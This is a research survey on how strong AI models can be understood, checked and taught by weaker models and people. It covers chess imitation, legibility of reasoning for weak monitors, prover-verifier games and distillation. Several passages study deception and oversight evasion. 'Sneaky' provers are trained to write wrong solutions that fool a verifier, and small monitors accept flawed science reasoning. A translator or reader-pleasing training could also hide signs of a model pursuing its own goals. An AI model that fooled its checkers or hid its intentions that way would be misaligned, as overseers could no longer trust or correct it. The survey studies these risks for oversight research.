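Most of Maia's advantage over Stockfish came from training on human games, rather than from matching the players' strength. The deepest Stockfish predicted about 36% of the moves of players rated 1100. The version of Maia trained on players rated 1900 predicted 46% of them, and the version trained at the right level predicted at most 51%. Players of different strengths evidently make many of the same moves and mistakes. Results from several weak models may therefore help a strong model predict another weak model for which it has few results.

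*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine separate networks with one, called Allie, trained on 91 million games. Allie's input includes both players' ratings, each represented as a blend of a "weak" signal for 500 and a "strong" signal for 3000, so a rating of 1750 is half of each. Allie predicted 55.7% of human moves, the best published result in 2024. The version of Maia closest to the players' ratings predicted 51.6%. Doubling the size of the network made little difference. The main limit was the number of recorded human games.

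Predicting moves well was not enough to make Allie as strong as its best opponents. To match them, Zhang and colleagues had to make it look ahead, and to calculate more in positions where it predicted that a person would think for longer. Maia and four versions of Allie played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. The version of Allie that varied its calculation was on average within 49 rating points of its opponents, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 57%. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had found that looking ahead made predictions of single moves worse. A program may therefore need one method to reproduce a player's overall results and another to predict the player's choices.

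Zhang and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, a language model that OpenAI had not built to play chess. Given a written record of the game so far, it predicted 53.7% of people's next moves, more than Maia did. Its training data probably included a great many human games. Strong models may be able to predict people's mistakes in other subjects for the same reason, if there is a similar record of them. There is no such record for a newly trained small model, so a strong model would first have to see some of its mistakes.

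## Writing reasoning that a weaker checker can follow

If a strong model leaves out steps that a weaker judge needs, the judge has to accept the conclusion on trust or reject it without a good reason. Scalable oversight therefore depends partly on legibility, meaning how easily a weaker reader (human or model) can follow and check a piece of reasoning.

It also depends on checking being easier than solving, and sometimes it is much easier. Roytburg and colleagues tested Phi-3-Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters that solves only 21% of MATH competition problems alone. They showed it stronger models' solutions, some with a planted error, and asked whether each was correct. It scored 86.5% on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions it accepted and the share of wrong ones it caught, where guessing gives 50%. But a checker's own test scores are a poor guide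 to what it can check. Llama-3.2-1B solves about as many of the problems alone yet scored only 40% at checking, and Phi-3-Mini fell to 57% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Transfer utility, step by step

Roytburg and colleagues calculate transfer utility, the measure introduced earlier, as follows:

1. A strong model solves a problem and writes out its reasoning. The researchers keep the reasoning only if the answer is right.
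2. They cut the reasoning off after three sentences, after six, after nine and so on, which gives a series of longer and longer openings.
3. A weak model gets the problem and one of the openings. It continues from there for up to 1,024 tokens and gives an answer.
4. After doing this for every opening, the researchers plot the weak model's accuracy against the share of the reasoning it had read.

Transfer utility is the average height of that curve:

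transfer utility = (a(2%) + a(4%) + ... + a(100%)) / 50

Here a(x) is the weak model's accuracy after reading the first x% of the reasoning. The study averaged the results of two weak models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B.

A hypothetical example with five points instead of fifty shows what the measure rewards.

| Share of the reasoning read | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Transfer utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
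| Model A shows every step | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 90% | 52% |
| Model B skips key steps | 15% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 90% | 33% |
| Model C starts with the answer | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The weak model does equally well with all three complete texts because each states the answer, which the model can copy. Model A scores higher than Model B because the early steps in its text already help the weak model. Model C scores highest without explaining anything. To catch such cases, Roytburg and colleagues added a second measure, which is high when the points where weak models first get the answer right are spread evenly through the text. This measure had a rank correlation of -0.91 with the length of the reasoning, so it mostly separated short reasoning from long.

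### Are the most accurate models the hardest to follow?

The study covered 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 open models on MATH, GPQA and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Its main finding is that the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility. Accuracy and transfer utility had a rank correlation of -0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, ranked first in accuracy and eleventh in transfer utility.

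The table shows seven of the 12 models. For the last column, the researchers left out every opening that already contained the right answer.

| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy rank | Transfer rank | Transfer rank without the answer (MATH, GPQA, LSAT) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 | 12, 12, 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2 | 9 | 11, 10, 10 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 | 6, 9, 4 |
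| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 12 | 10, 5, 11 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 12 | 7 | 9, 6, 5 |

These rankings don't support the headline claim. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranks third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 ranks fourth in accuracy and third in transfer utility. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the overall ranks on the two measures is only -0.17. Without the two closely related GPT-OSS models, it is +0.27.

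The figure of -0.39 comes from pooling the three sets of questions. The models were most accurate on MATH, where transfer utility was lowest, and least accurate on GPQA, where it was highest. GPQA is multiple-choice, so weak models can gain points by guessing. Differences between the question sets therefore make the pooled correlation more negative. When each set is calculated separately from the published scores, the correlation is about -0.25 on MATH, -0.13 on GPQA and -0.06 on the LSAT, and with 12 models any of these could be chance. The researchers also limited each response to 8,192 tokens, which probably lowered the accuracy of the wordiest models, and those models tend to have the highest transfer utility.

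Kimi-K2-Thinking's first place is also doubtful, since it drops to sixth, ninth and fourth on the three sets when the openings that contain the answer are removed. Part of its score seems to come from stating the answer early and then continuing to work. But DeepSeek-R1 stays in the top three on every set, so an accurate model can be easy to follow. The GPT-OSS models remain near the bottom.

A likely reason is that they write so little. Transfer utility had a correlation of 0.68 with length, and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 581 tokens on MATH, compared with 2,164 for Kimi-K2-Thinking. But length doesn't explain all of the variation, since QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 both averaged about 1,300 tokens on MATH and had transfer utilities of 53% and 41%.

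Reasoning that suits one weak model mostly suits others. The rankings from Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B had an average correlation of 0.90, and on a subset of MATH problems even Llama-3.3-70B, a much stronger model, gave nearly the same ranking as Phi-3-Mini (0.92). A Qwen model did gain modestly more from the reasoning of models built on Qwen than from that of other models. Still, a strong model that learns to write for one small model has probably learned most of what it needs to write for another.

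### From following to checking

Transfer utility covers only correct reasoning, but a monitor has to catch incorrect reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues therefore had weak models judge complete solutions, some with a planted error and some with a strong model's own mistakes. They then checked whether models with high transfer utility were also easier to monitor.

On MATH, higher transfer utility went with better monitoring by Phi-3-Mini. Transfer utility had a correlation of about 0.9 with the share of the monitor's alarms that were justified, for both planted and real errors. Its correlation with a combined score for justified alarms and errors caught was 0.85 for planted errors and 0.81 for real ones. On the LSAT, higher transfer utility went with fewer false alarms about planted errors, but Phi-3-Mini didn't catch more of those errors.

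On GPQA the pattern reversed for real mistakes. The table shows the share of each strong model's own mistakes that Phi-3-Mini caught.

| Strong model | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 3% |
| QwQ-32B | 85% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35% | 25% |

Phi-3-Mini accepted every wrong science solution it saw from Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the two models with the highest transfer utility on GPQA. Phi-3-Mini can check a line of algebra by redoing it, but it can't check a chemistry claim if it lacks the relevant fact. Long, detailed reasoning may then add more claims that it accepts without being able to check them. Length seems to matter, because the relationship between transfer utility and monitoring on GPQA was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for it.

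Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest monitor, was no better than guessing on MATH, and it did worse at detecting planted errors in the reasoning of models with high transfer utility. Transfer utility helps predict whether a monitor will succeed only if the monitor knows enough to check the steps. Even on MATH, the evidence is a correlation across 11 models, and the researchers did not test whether training a model to write with higher transfer utility improves monitoring.

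### Training a writer against a weak checker

An earlier line of work trains the writer and the checker together. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. Both are now far behind the frontier, but later work still builds on the design.

The game has a "prover", a strong model that writes solutions, and a "verifier", a much smaller model that scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover's instructions are either to be helpful, by writing correct solutions that the verifier will accept, or to be sneaky, by writing wrong solutions that it will accept. Ideally, the verifier would accept every correct solution from the helpful prover, which Kirchner and colleagues call completeness, and reject any wrong solution that an equally capable prover could write,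 which they call soundness. Transfer utility tests something close to completeness but does not test soundness.

In each training round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from all earlier rounds. The prover then trains in both roles against this verifier. The errors that fooled the verifier are added to the training data for the next one.

In the version that worked best, the prover's reward depends on how far a solution's score is above the average for its batch. For a solution 2 points above average, the rewards are:

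| Prover's role | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful | +2 | -2 |
| Sneaky | -2 | +2 |

Any solution that scores at or below the average gets -1, whether it is right or wrong. The helpful prover therefore gets a lower reward for a convincing mistake than for an unconvincing one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put playing the right role ahead of being convincing. With that reward, the sneaky prover didn't consistently need more training to fool each new verifier. They suspect that the two provers developed different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

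For comparison, they trained another model only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem several ways in a row, and its solutions became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution got slower and less accurate at judging them. The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge from round to round, and ended up about as easy to judge as the original model's. So training against a small model also produced solutions that people could check. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to spot, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

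The method worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate provers, but their solutions were also hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all, and that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They did not rule out poorly chosen training settings as a cause.

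They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, without assigned roles or any check of the answer. The verifiers became somewhat more robust, but people showed no clear improvement in judging the solutions. Training a model only to win a weak reader's approval can therefore be useless or harmful. The full game avoids this by using problems with known answers, but such answers are often unavailable for the hard tasks where oversight matters most.

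### Separating solving from explaining

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

Some of that loss in accuracy may arise because the prover must use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it to a small verifier. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested using a second model to turn the working into a readable proof, and Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver purely for accuracy, then froze it and trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions. A faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, while a sneaky translator is given the correct answer and must argue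 convincingly for a different one. As before, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

The solver and translator were both versions of Llama-2-7B, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The accuracies on these grade-school problems are so low partly because all three models are small and old.

| System | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original model | 9.6% |
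| Solver trained for accuracy | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The design nearly guarantees this, since a translator that repeats the solver's answers must have the same accuracy. It is less clear whether its proofs are easier to check. Kim and Lee found that the proofs became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the second verifier than the first. But they did not test the proofs on people or report how accurately the verifier judged them.

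The comparison with the ordinary game is also somewhat unfair. Its prover had to write the proof immediately, while the translator started from a finished solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that letting the ordinary prover think first might have recovered much of the lost accuracy. That result would still support separating the two jobs, because the prover would then be working privately before writing a public proof.

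Using a separate translator has a drawback for oversight, because a translated proof can show that an answer is correct but may not reflect how the solver reached it. This matters little for a mathematics problem, but it matters more if the judge is looking for signs that a model is pursuing a goal of its own, since the translator could leave those signs out. However, Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's working to please a reader may teach it to hide its intentions. A separate translator leaves the working unchanged, so a monitor can still read it.

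### Playing for a weaker partner

A prover in these games learns what its checker can follow from feedback, by testing solutions on it thousands of times. A model that writes once for a reader it can't test has to predict how that reader will interpret the text. Chess engines show how the two approaches compare when a strong player has to leave a weaker player a position it can handle.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) paired strong chess engines with Maia, which imitates human players, at a rating of 1100. In the "tag team" games, a coin flip before each move decides which partner plays it. The partners can't consult, so a brilliant move doesn't help if the weak partner can't follow it up. In "hand and brain", the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses the move.

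The researchers built three engines for these games:

- The "attuned" engine is a version of Leela, the very strong engine described earlier, with extra training on games in which Leela and Maia shared a side. It learned from feedback.
- The "expector" uses foresight. In the tag-team game it works through who might play the next two moves and uses copies of the other players to predict what they would do.
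- The "tree" engine is Maia with the ability to look ahead, so it searches mainly through moves that a weak player would consider.

All three beat Leela when both sides had a Maia as the weak partner. The expector did best in tag team, scoring 66% (counting a draw as half a win), and the tree engine did best in hand and brain, with 60%. In ordinary chess against Leela, the expector built for tag team scored only 14% and the tree engine 0.5%. A plain Maia playing as the strong partner lost to Leela's team, so being weaker does not explain the three systems' wins.

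In tag team, the expector played slightly weaker moves than Leela, but they helped its partner play better. The expector's moves lowered winning chances by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Its partner's moves lowered them by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for those of Leela's partner.

Part of that gap came from leading the opposing weak player into mistakes. The expector set traps that made the opposing Maia's next move 1.38 points worse. The attuned engine set smaller traps and did not measurably improve its partner's next move. In hand and brain, the tree engine's choices made its own partner's moves slightly worse, and it seems to have won by provoking errors from its opponents. Knowledge of a weak player can be used to help it or to trick it, much as the helpful and sneaky provers are one model with different instructions.

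Compatibility also depended on the partner's style. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a Stockfish weakened to the same level, engines built for Maia lost to Leela's team, and engines built for the weakened Stockfish did no better when paired with Maia. Differences between human-like players mattered less. An expector that modeled its partner as a generic Maia won clearly with 18 of 23 engines that imitate particular people, although its median score fell to 53%. Language models may be easier to write for, because transfer utility varied little between readers. But those readers were all similarly trained language models, and a person may need something different.

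### Adapting to a human reader

Human readers can tell a model during the conversation when they are lost. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model, explain the sleep cycle, black holes or the board game Quarto to 277 people. About half of them talked to a version instructed to keep checking what they understood and to adjust its explanations.

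Only 14 conversations with that version contained a clear signal that the person hadn't understood. The researchers compared the model's explanations before and after the signal, using a readability formula based on long words and long sentences. The text became about 15% simpler for sleep and 14% simpler for black holes, but 38% more complex for Quarto. On average, complexity fell by 7%, far too small a change to distinguish from chance with so few conversations. Simpler text is also not always the right response, since someone confused by the rules of a game may need them stated more exactly.

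With the instructions, the model asked more questions and wrote shorter replies, and people rated it as more responsive. But these people did no better on a test afterwards, answering 74.6% of questions correctly, compared with 75.1% for people who talked to the version without the instructions. Their scores were more spread out, so the approach may have helped some people and hindered others. People who explained more of the topic themselves tended to score slightly higher. This suggests that a reader's attempt to explain may be the most useful feedback, because it reveals mistakes the reader hasn't noticed.

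Without feedback from the reader, a model has to adapt to a description of them. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) asked models to answer 98 scientific questions in five versions, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. They measured jargon as the share of words not on a list of 3,000 familiar ones, and counted how often that share rose at all four steps from one version to the next. They then repeated the test with a wider range of readers, from a child to an expert.

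| Model | Jargon rose at every step, student to senior researcher | Jargon rose at every step, child to expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 47% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 27% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 18% |

Five texts in random order would pass this test less than 1% of the time, so all of these models can adapt their writing to different readers, though only coarsely. All five models nearly always used less jargon for the college student than for the junior PhD student, but the share of correct changes between the postdoctoral researcher and the senior researcher was between 28% and 77%. Length rose with the reader's expertise much more reliably than jargon or the number of facts did, so a version for a more expert reader was often just longer.

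The study measured the texts but did not test whether each version suited its intended reader. In a separate trial with 16 people, most of them from research or technical backgrounds, 13 liked having a slider for choosing the level themselves, and ten said the levels should be more distinct. With the slider, the model does not have to predict which level a reader needs, because readers can change it as soon as a text is too hard.

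Ordinary training probably does little to improve a model's ability to predict what weaker readers can understand. Developers often train models to write answers that score highly with a reward model, a program that rates text. Roytburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between three reward models' scores and transfer utility on problems that every strong model had solved. If the weaker reader is itself a model, a strong model can write several explanations and see which ones the reader can finish. This takes little compute for a reader the size of Phi-3-Mini, but it selects for persuasive explanations as well as clear ones unless someone also tests the reader on wrong explanations. None of these studies tested whether a particular weak model follows text that a strong model wrote for it better than text written simply to be clear. That comparison would show how well strong models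 can predict what weaker ones will understand.

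## Choosing what a weaker model can learn from

Training material has to change how a weak model handles new problems once the material is gone, whereas an explanation in a prompt only has to help while the model is reading it. Researchers therefore measure learnability on new problems, with no explanation in the prompt. Suppose a weak model solves 20% of problems alone, 90% with a strong model's solutions in the prompt, but only 26% after training on a few thousand such solutions. To compare two sets of training material, researchers can train a copy of the same model on each. Both copies start from the same score, so the one with the higher final score learned more from its material.

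### Small students and strong teachers

In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on text from a "teacher", which is usually stronger. Li and colleagues compared long and short solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems as training data for ten students. QwQ-32B-Preview, which reasons at length, wrote the long solutions, and Qwen2.5-32B wrote the short ones. A second comparison used Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-3B as teachers. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks for eight of the students.

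| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
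| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

All the students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short solutions, and all the larger ones learned more from long solutions. The evidence about teacher size is weaker. Li and colleagues conclude that small students learn better from small teachers, but only the three smallest did, and both 3B students did slightly better with the large teacher. One of the benchmarks, AIME, has only 30 problems, so one more right answer raises a student's average by 0.7 points, which is nearly the whole difference between the two teachers for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

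Small students may be limited mainly by a lack of background knowledge rather than by their size. A 1.5B model that specialises in mathematics had a smaller gap between long and short solutions than a general model of the same size. Training had its largest effect on words such as "wait" and "but", which suggests that students pick up the style of long reasoning more readily than its content.

Li and colleagues address this by mixing long and short solutions, with one long solution for every four short ones. Qwen2.5-3B trained on this mix averaged 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportion gave 45.8, about six points more than either teacher alone. They chose the proportion that scored best on these same benchmarks, which probably exaggerates the gain a little. Still, long reasoning seems to help a small student when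 it makes up a minor part of the training.

The 2025 study *Through the Valley* confirms the basic problem. It found that models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters often got substantially worse after training on 8,000 to 16,000 examples of long reasoning. Li and colleagues used 7,500 problems, just below that range, so some of the gap they found may come from too little data.

Other studies found that stronger teachers do produce better students. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), the scores of GPT-3 students rose with those of their teachers. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained students with under a billion parameters to write summaries. A teacher that reasoned before answering scored 88.6 on a quality checklist, and a teacher of the same size that didn't scored 68.8. Their students scored 75.1 and 56.9, a gap nearly as large. *Revisiting the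 Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that the smallest students learned more from weaker teachers on some tasks but not others, and that the advantage of a much stronger teacher usually outweighed this effect. A good summary is short enough for a small model to imitate, which may be why the teacher's quality mattered more in summarization than in long mathematical reasoning.

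A teacher's score on the task is therefore an unreliable guide to how well its students will do. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* paired 11 teachers with five students on mathematics problems. The students' scores after training had an average rank correlation of 0.23 with the teachers' own scores and 0.01 with the teachers' sizes.

In *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on explanations of faults in a simulated spacecraft hinge, written by nine teacher models. The teachers' own scores at diagnosing faults had almost no correlation with their students' scores (-0.07). Qwen3.5-27B was the best teacher at diagnosing faults, with a score of 0.58 out of 1, but its student reached only 0.59. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.38 and its student 0.77.

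This is weak evidence that ability doesn't matter. To control costs, Sun and colleagues collected different numbers of explanations from different teachers. Qwen3.5-27B supplied 122 usable ones and DeepSeek-V3 supplied 687, and across all 11 teachers the number of explanations correlated at 0.92 with the student's score. The teachers also saw the correct diagnosis before writing, so they hardly needed to be good at diagnosis. With only nine teachers, even a fairly strong relationship could have gone unnoticed.

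### Good explanations that teach badly

Transfer utility doesn't reliably identify good teachers. Roytburg and colleagues ranked 12 models by transfer utility, with DeepSeek-R1 third and Magistral-Small last. In another study, Qwen2.5-3B scored slightly higher after training on Magistral-Small's reasoning (30.6) than on DeepSeek-R1's (29.6), while Qwen3-14B did much better with DeepSeek-R1's (77.1 against 68.8). GPT-OSS-120B was near the bottom both in transfer utility and as a teacher. Only a few models appear in both studies, so transfer utility and teaching quality could still be related.

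*Context-CoT* (2026) gives a clearer case of explanations that read well but are poor training material. It trained Qwen3.5-4B to answer questions from information in a supplied text. The model scored 9.1% before training and 12.9% after training on explanations produced by the study's own method. When the teacher could see the reference answer while writing, its explanations were fluent, but training on them left the student below 9.1%. An explanation that starts from a known answer can justify it without showing how to find it. Such an explanation would presumably still help a model that had it in the prompt, because it leads to the right answer.

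Training with help can also make a model depend on that help. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions with supporting passages. Models trained with more passages did better when the test included passages, but generally worse when it included none or the passages were misleading.

Choosing the most helpful explanation for each question separately may also not produce the best training set. *Aligning Teacher with Student Preferences for Tailored Training Data Generation* (2024) put draft explanations in a small model's prompt as examples and measured how well it then answered other questions. More detailed explanations were not reliably better. The most helpful reasoning strategy varied from question to question, but training worked better when all the examples for a task used the same strategy.

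### Can a teacher foresee what will help?

An early attempt to give a teacher a model of its student used language models that are now long out of date. Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, let a teacher explain only some of the questions in a test. The teacher first saw a few examples of the student's answers with and without an explanation. For each new question, it then estimated the student's confidence in the right answer in both situations:

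expected utility = confidence with the explanation - confidence without it

If the teacher expects an explanation to raise the student's confidence from 30% to 80% on one question and from 90% to 95% on another, it explains the first.

The main experiment used general-knowledge questions that take several steps to answer. The student, Flan-T5-Large, got 58% right on its own and 63% when the larger Flan-T5-XL explained every question. It got 71% when the teacher explained only the 40% of questions with the highest expected utility. Explaining fewer questions worked better because some of the teacher's explanations were wrong or unhelpful. When the questions were chosen using the student's actual confidence before and after each explanation, the best score was 81%, so the teacher's estimates could be improved a lot.

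The teacher also knew the correct answers when it made these choices. When it had to rely on its own answers, choosing questions this way raised the student's score by at most 2 points with explanations for 20% of questions, compared with up to 7 points otherwise. Without the correct answers, a much stronger teacher, LLaMA-65B, raised LLaMA-7B's score by up to 5 points. Tailoring the wording to the student added about 2 points, which could be due to chance. The teachers in Saha and colleagues' experiments therefore showed some skill at choosing when to explain, but little at choosing how. All of this help came through the student's prompt, with no training.

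Newer models can predict the results of training to some extent. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) had five models predict how 288 ideas for improving a machine learning system would change its final score. Predictions from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for about half the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). All five models underestimated large changes. These underestimates wouldn't affect a choice between two lessons if the model ranked them correctly, but they would matter when deciding whether a lesson is worth training on.

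In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed forecasters the settings and the first 20% of a training run. In one set of runs, a change to the code took effect only after that point. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 used a description of the change to correctly predict which run would end up better in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead would have been right 46% of the time. However, none of the forecasters reliably recognised runs that would fail. A teacher needs that skill too, since two of the students in the spacecraft study broke down and often produced unusable output.

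The closest test of a strong model choosing lessons is *AutoDataBench* (2026), in which GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-3 repeatedly revised a model's training data. They predicted the score before each evaluation and saw the result afterwards. On a retrieval task, their forecasts were off by 0.64 and 1.55 points on average, and forecasts generally improved after the first few evaluations. These errors are hard to judge without knowing how far off a forecast of "no change" would have been. Forecasting also seemed to make the models slightly worse at improving the data. The improvement with feedback resembles the effect of past results on forecasts of whether a model will answer correctly.

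### Training a teacher on its student's reactions

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, replace the teacher's guess about the student with a reward that the student's own probabilities determine. The teacher gets a problem together with its correct solution, and has to write an explanation that leads from one to the other. It doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. But seeing the answer is also what led to harmful explanations in *Context-CoT*, so the reward has to discourage explanations that only make sense to someone who already knows the answer:

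reward = understanding of the solution - λ × unfamiliarity of the steps

The number λ sets how heavily the second term counts.

For the first term, the student reads the question and the explanation, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each token of the correct solution. The term is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities, plus a multiple of the lowest logarithm. Including the lowest ensures that a single confusing part still counts in a long solution. With only this term, the teacher could get a high reward by copying the solution into its explanation.

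The second term compares two sets of predictions for each token of the explanation. The teacher is given the solution when it makes its predictions, while the student is given only the question and the explanation so far. The researchers measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. They average it over the explanation and add a multiple of the largest value, so that one step that is hard to follow still counts when the other steps are easy.

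Suppose an explanation of x⁴ + 4x² + 4 starts by rewriting it as (x² + 2)². The teacher has seen the solution and gives this step a probability of 95%. Counting all other possible steps as one alternative, the divergence is about 0.7 if the student gives the step 40%, and about 4.2 if the student gives it 1%. The term comes close to measuring the curse of knowledge directly, since it is large when a step is obvious only to someone who has seen the solution.

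Cetin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher this way and compared its explanations with much larger models' reasoning, which other developers had cleaned up for training. The scores are averages over two mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

| Student | Score before training | Training examples | After reasoning from larger models | After explanations from the 7B teacher |
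| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2 | 1,000 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2 | 17,000 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.2 | 1,000 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.2 | 17,000 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

The small teacher won every comparison, and its advantage was largest when there were few examples. With 17,000 examples, its lead on AIME was only one problem for both students, so those two results are less certain.

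The reward doesn't measure learnability directly, because the student doesn't train while the teacher does. Its first term measures how much an explanation helps the student when it is in the prompt, and the second is meant to exclude help that won't last. The students' final scores suggest that the combination is a reasonable substitute for measuring learnability directly. The teacher learned from how a 7B student scored its explanations, but they also helped the 32B student, so they weren't very specific to one model. Once trained, the teacher can write without a student, but training it took 128,000 practice explanations scored by a student model.

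A teacher may also have to respond to the student's own attempts. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the reasoning and the teacher's feedback makes each token more or less likely in future. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, found that a teacher can be much less accurate when it continues a student's partial reasoning than when it solves the problem from the beginning. They trained a 4B teacher to finish incomplete attempts by Qwen3-1.7B, with a reward for reaching the right answer. The student's average on eight benchmarks rose from 22.5% to 47.7%, compared with 45.4% for the best alternative method, which used a teacher trained to solve whole problems. The teacher also slightly outperformed the alternatives with Qwen3-0.6B, whose attempts had not been used in its training. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) likewise adjusts a teacher's reasoning to its student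 before distillation, and reports that Qwen and Gemma students improved while the teacher's own reasoning got no worse.

### Finding the skills a student lacks

A strong model can also choose training problems by identifying the skills a student lacks. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of skills that mathematics problems require, such as basic algebra, and a record of which training problems use each one. The student answers 1,000 validation questions, and a separate model scores each step of its answers to find the questions the student struggled with. The teacher, GPT-4o-mini, reads the student's answers to those questions and lists the missing skills. The researchers then either pick more training problems that use those skills or have the teacher write new ones.

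The table gives averages over nine benchmark scores.

| Training problems | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 30.5 | 39.4 |
| The standard MATH training set | 31.1 | 40.0 |
| Only the hardest problems | 33.3 | 40.1 |
| Problems similar to those the student struggled with | 32.8 | 41.6 |
| Existing problems that use the missing skills | 36.5 | 44.1 |
| New problems that use the missing skills | 37.2 | 44.6 |

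Choosing problems similar to the ones the student failed uses much of the same information but works less well. A student that gets a hard geometry problem wrong may have made an algebra mistake, which more geometry problems won't fix. He et al. found that models trained extensively on MATH still struggled with basic algebra. The skills Llama-3.2-1B most often lacked were also not the most common ones in the training set. A teacher that followed the order of a textbook, as the algebra teachers did, would probably have moved on to harder topics.

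About a third of Llama-3.2-3B's gain from new problems comes from two AIME tests of 30 problems each, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but the model also improved on all seven other scores. GPT-4o-mini was already a modest model in 2025, so diagnosing a student from its answers apparently doesn't require a frontier model. We learn little from this about whether a teacher could list the missing skills without seeing any answers.

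### Filtering AlphaZero's concepts

When the teacher knows things that no person has written down, researchers have no list of skills to start from. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new chess ideas inside AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They represented each candidate concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations that separates the lines of play it chooses from those it rejects.

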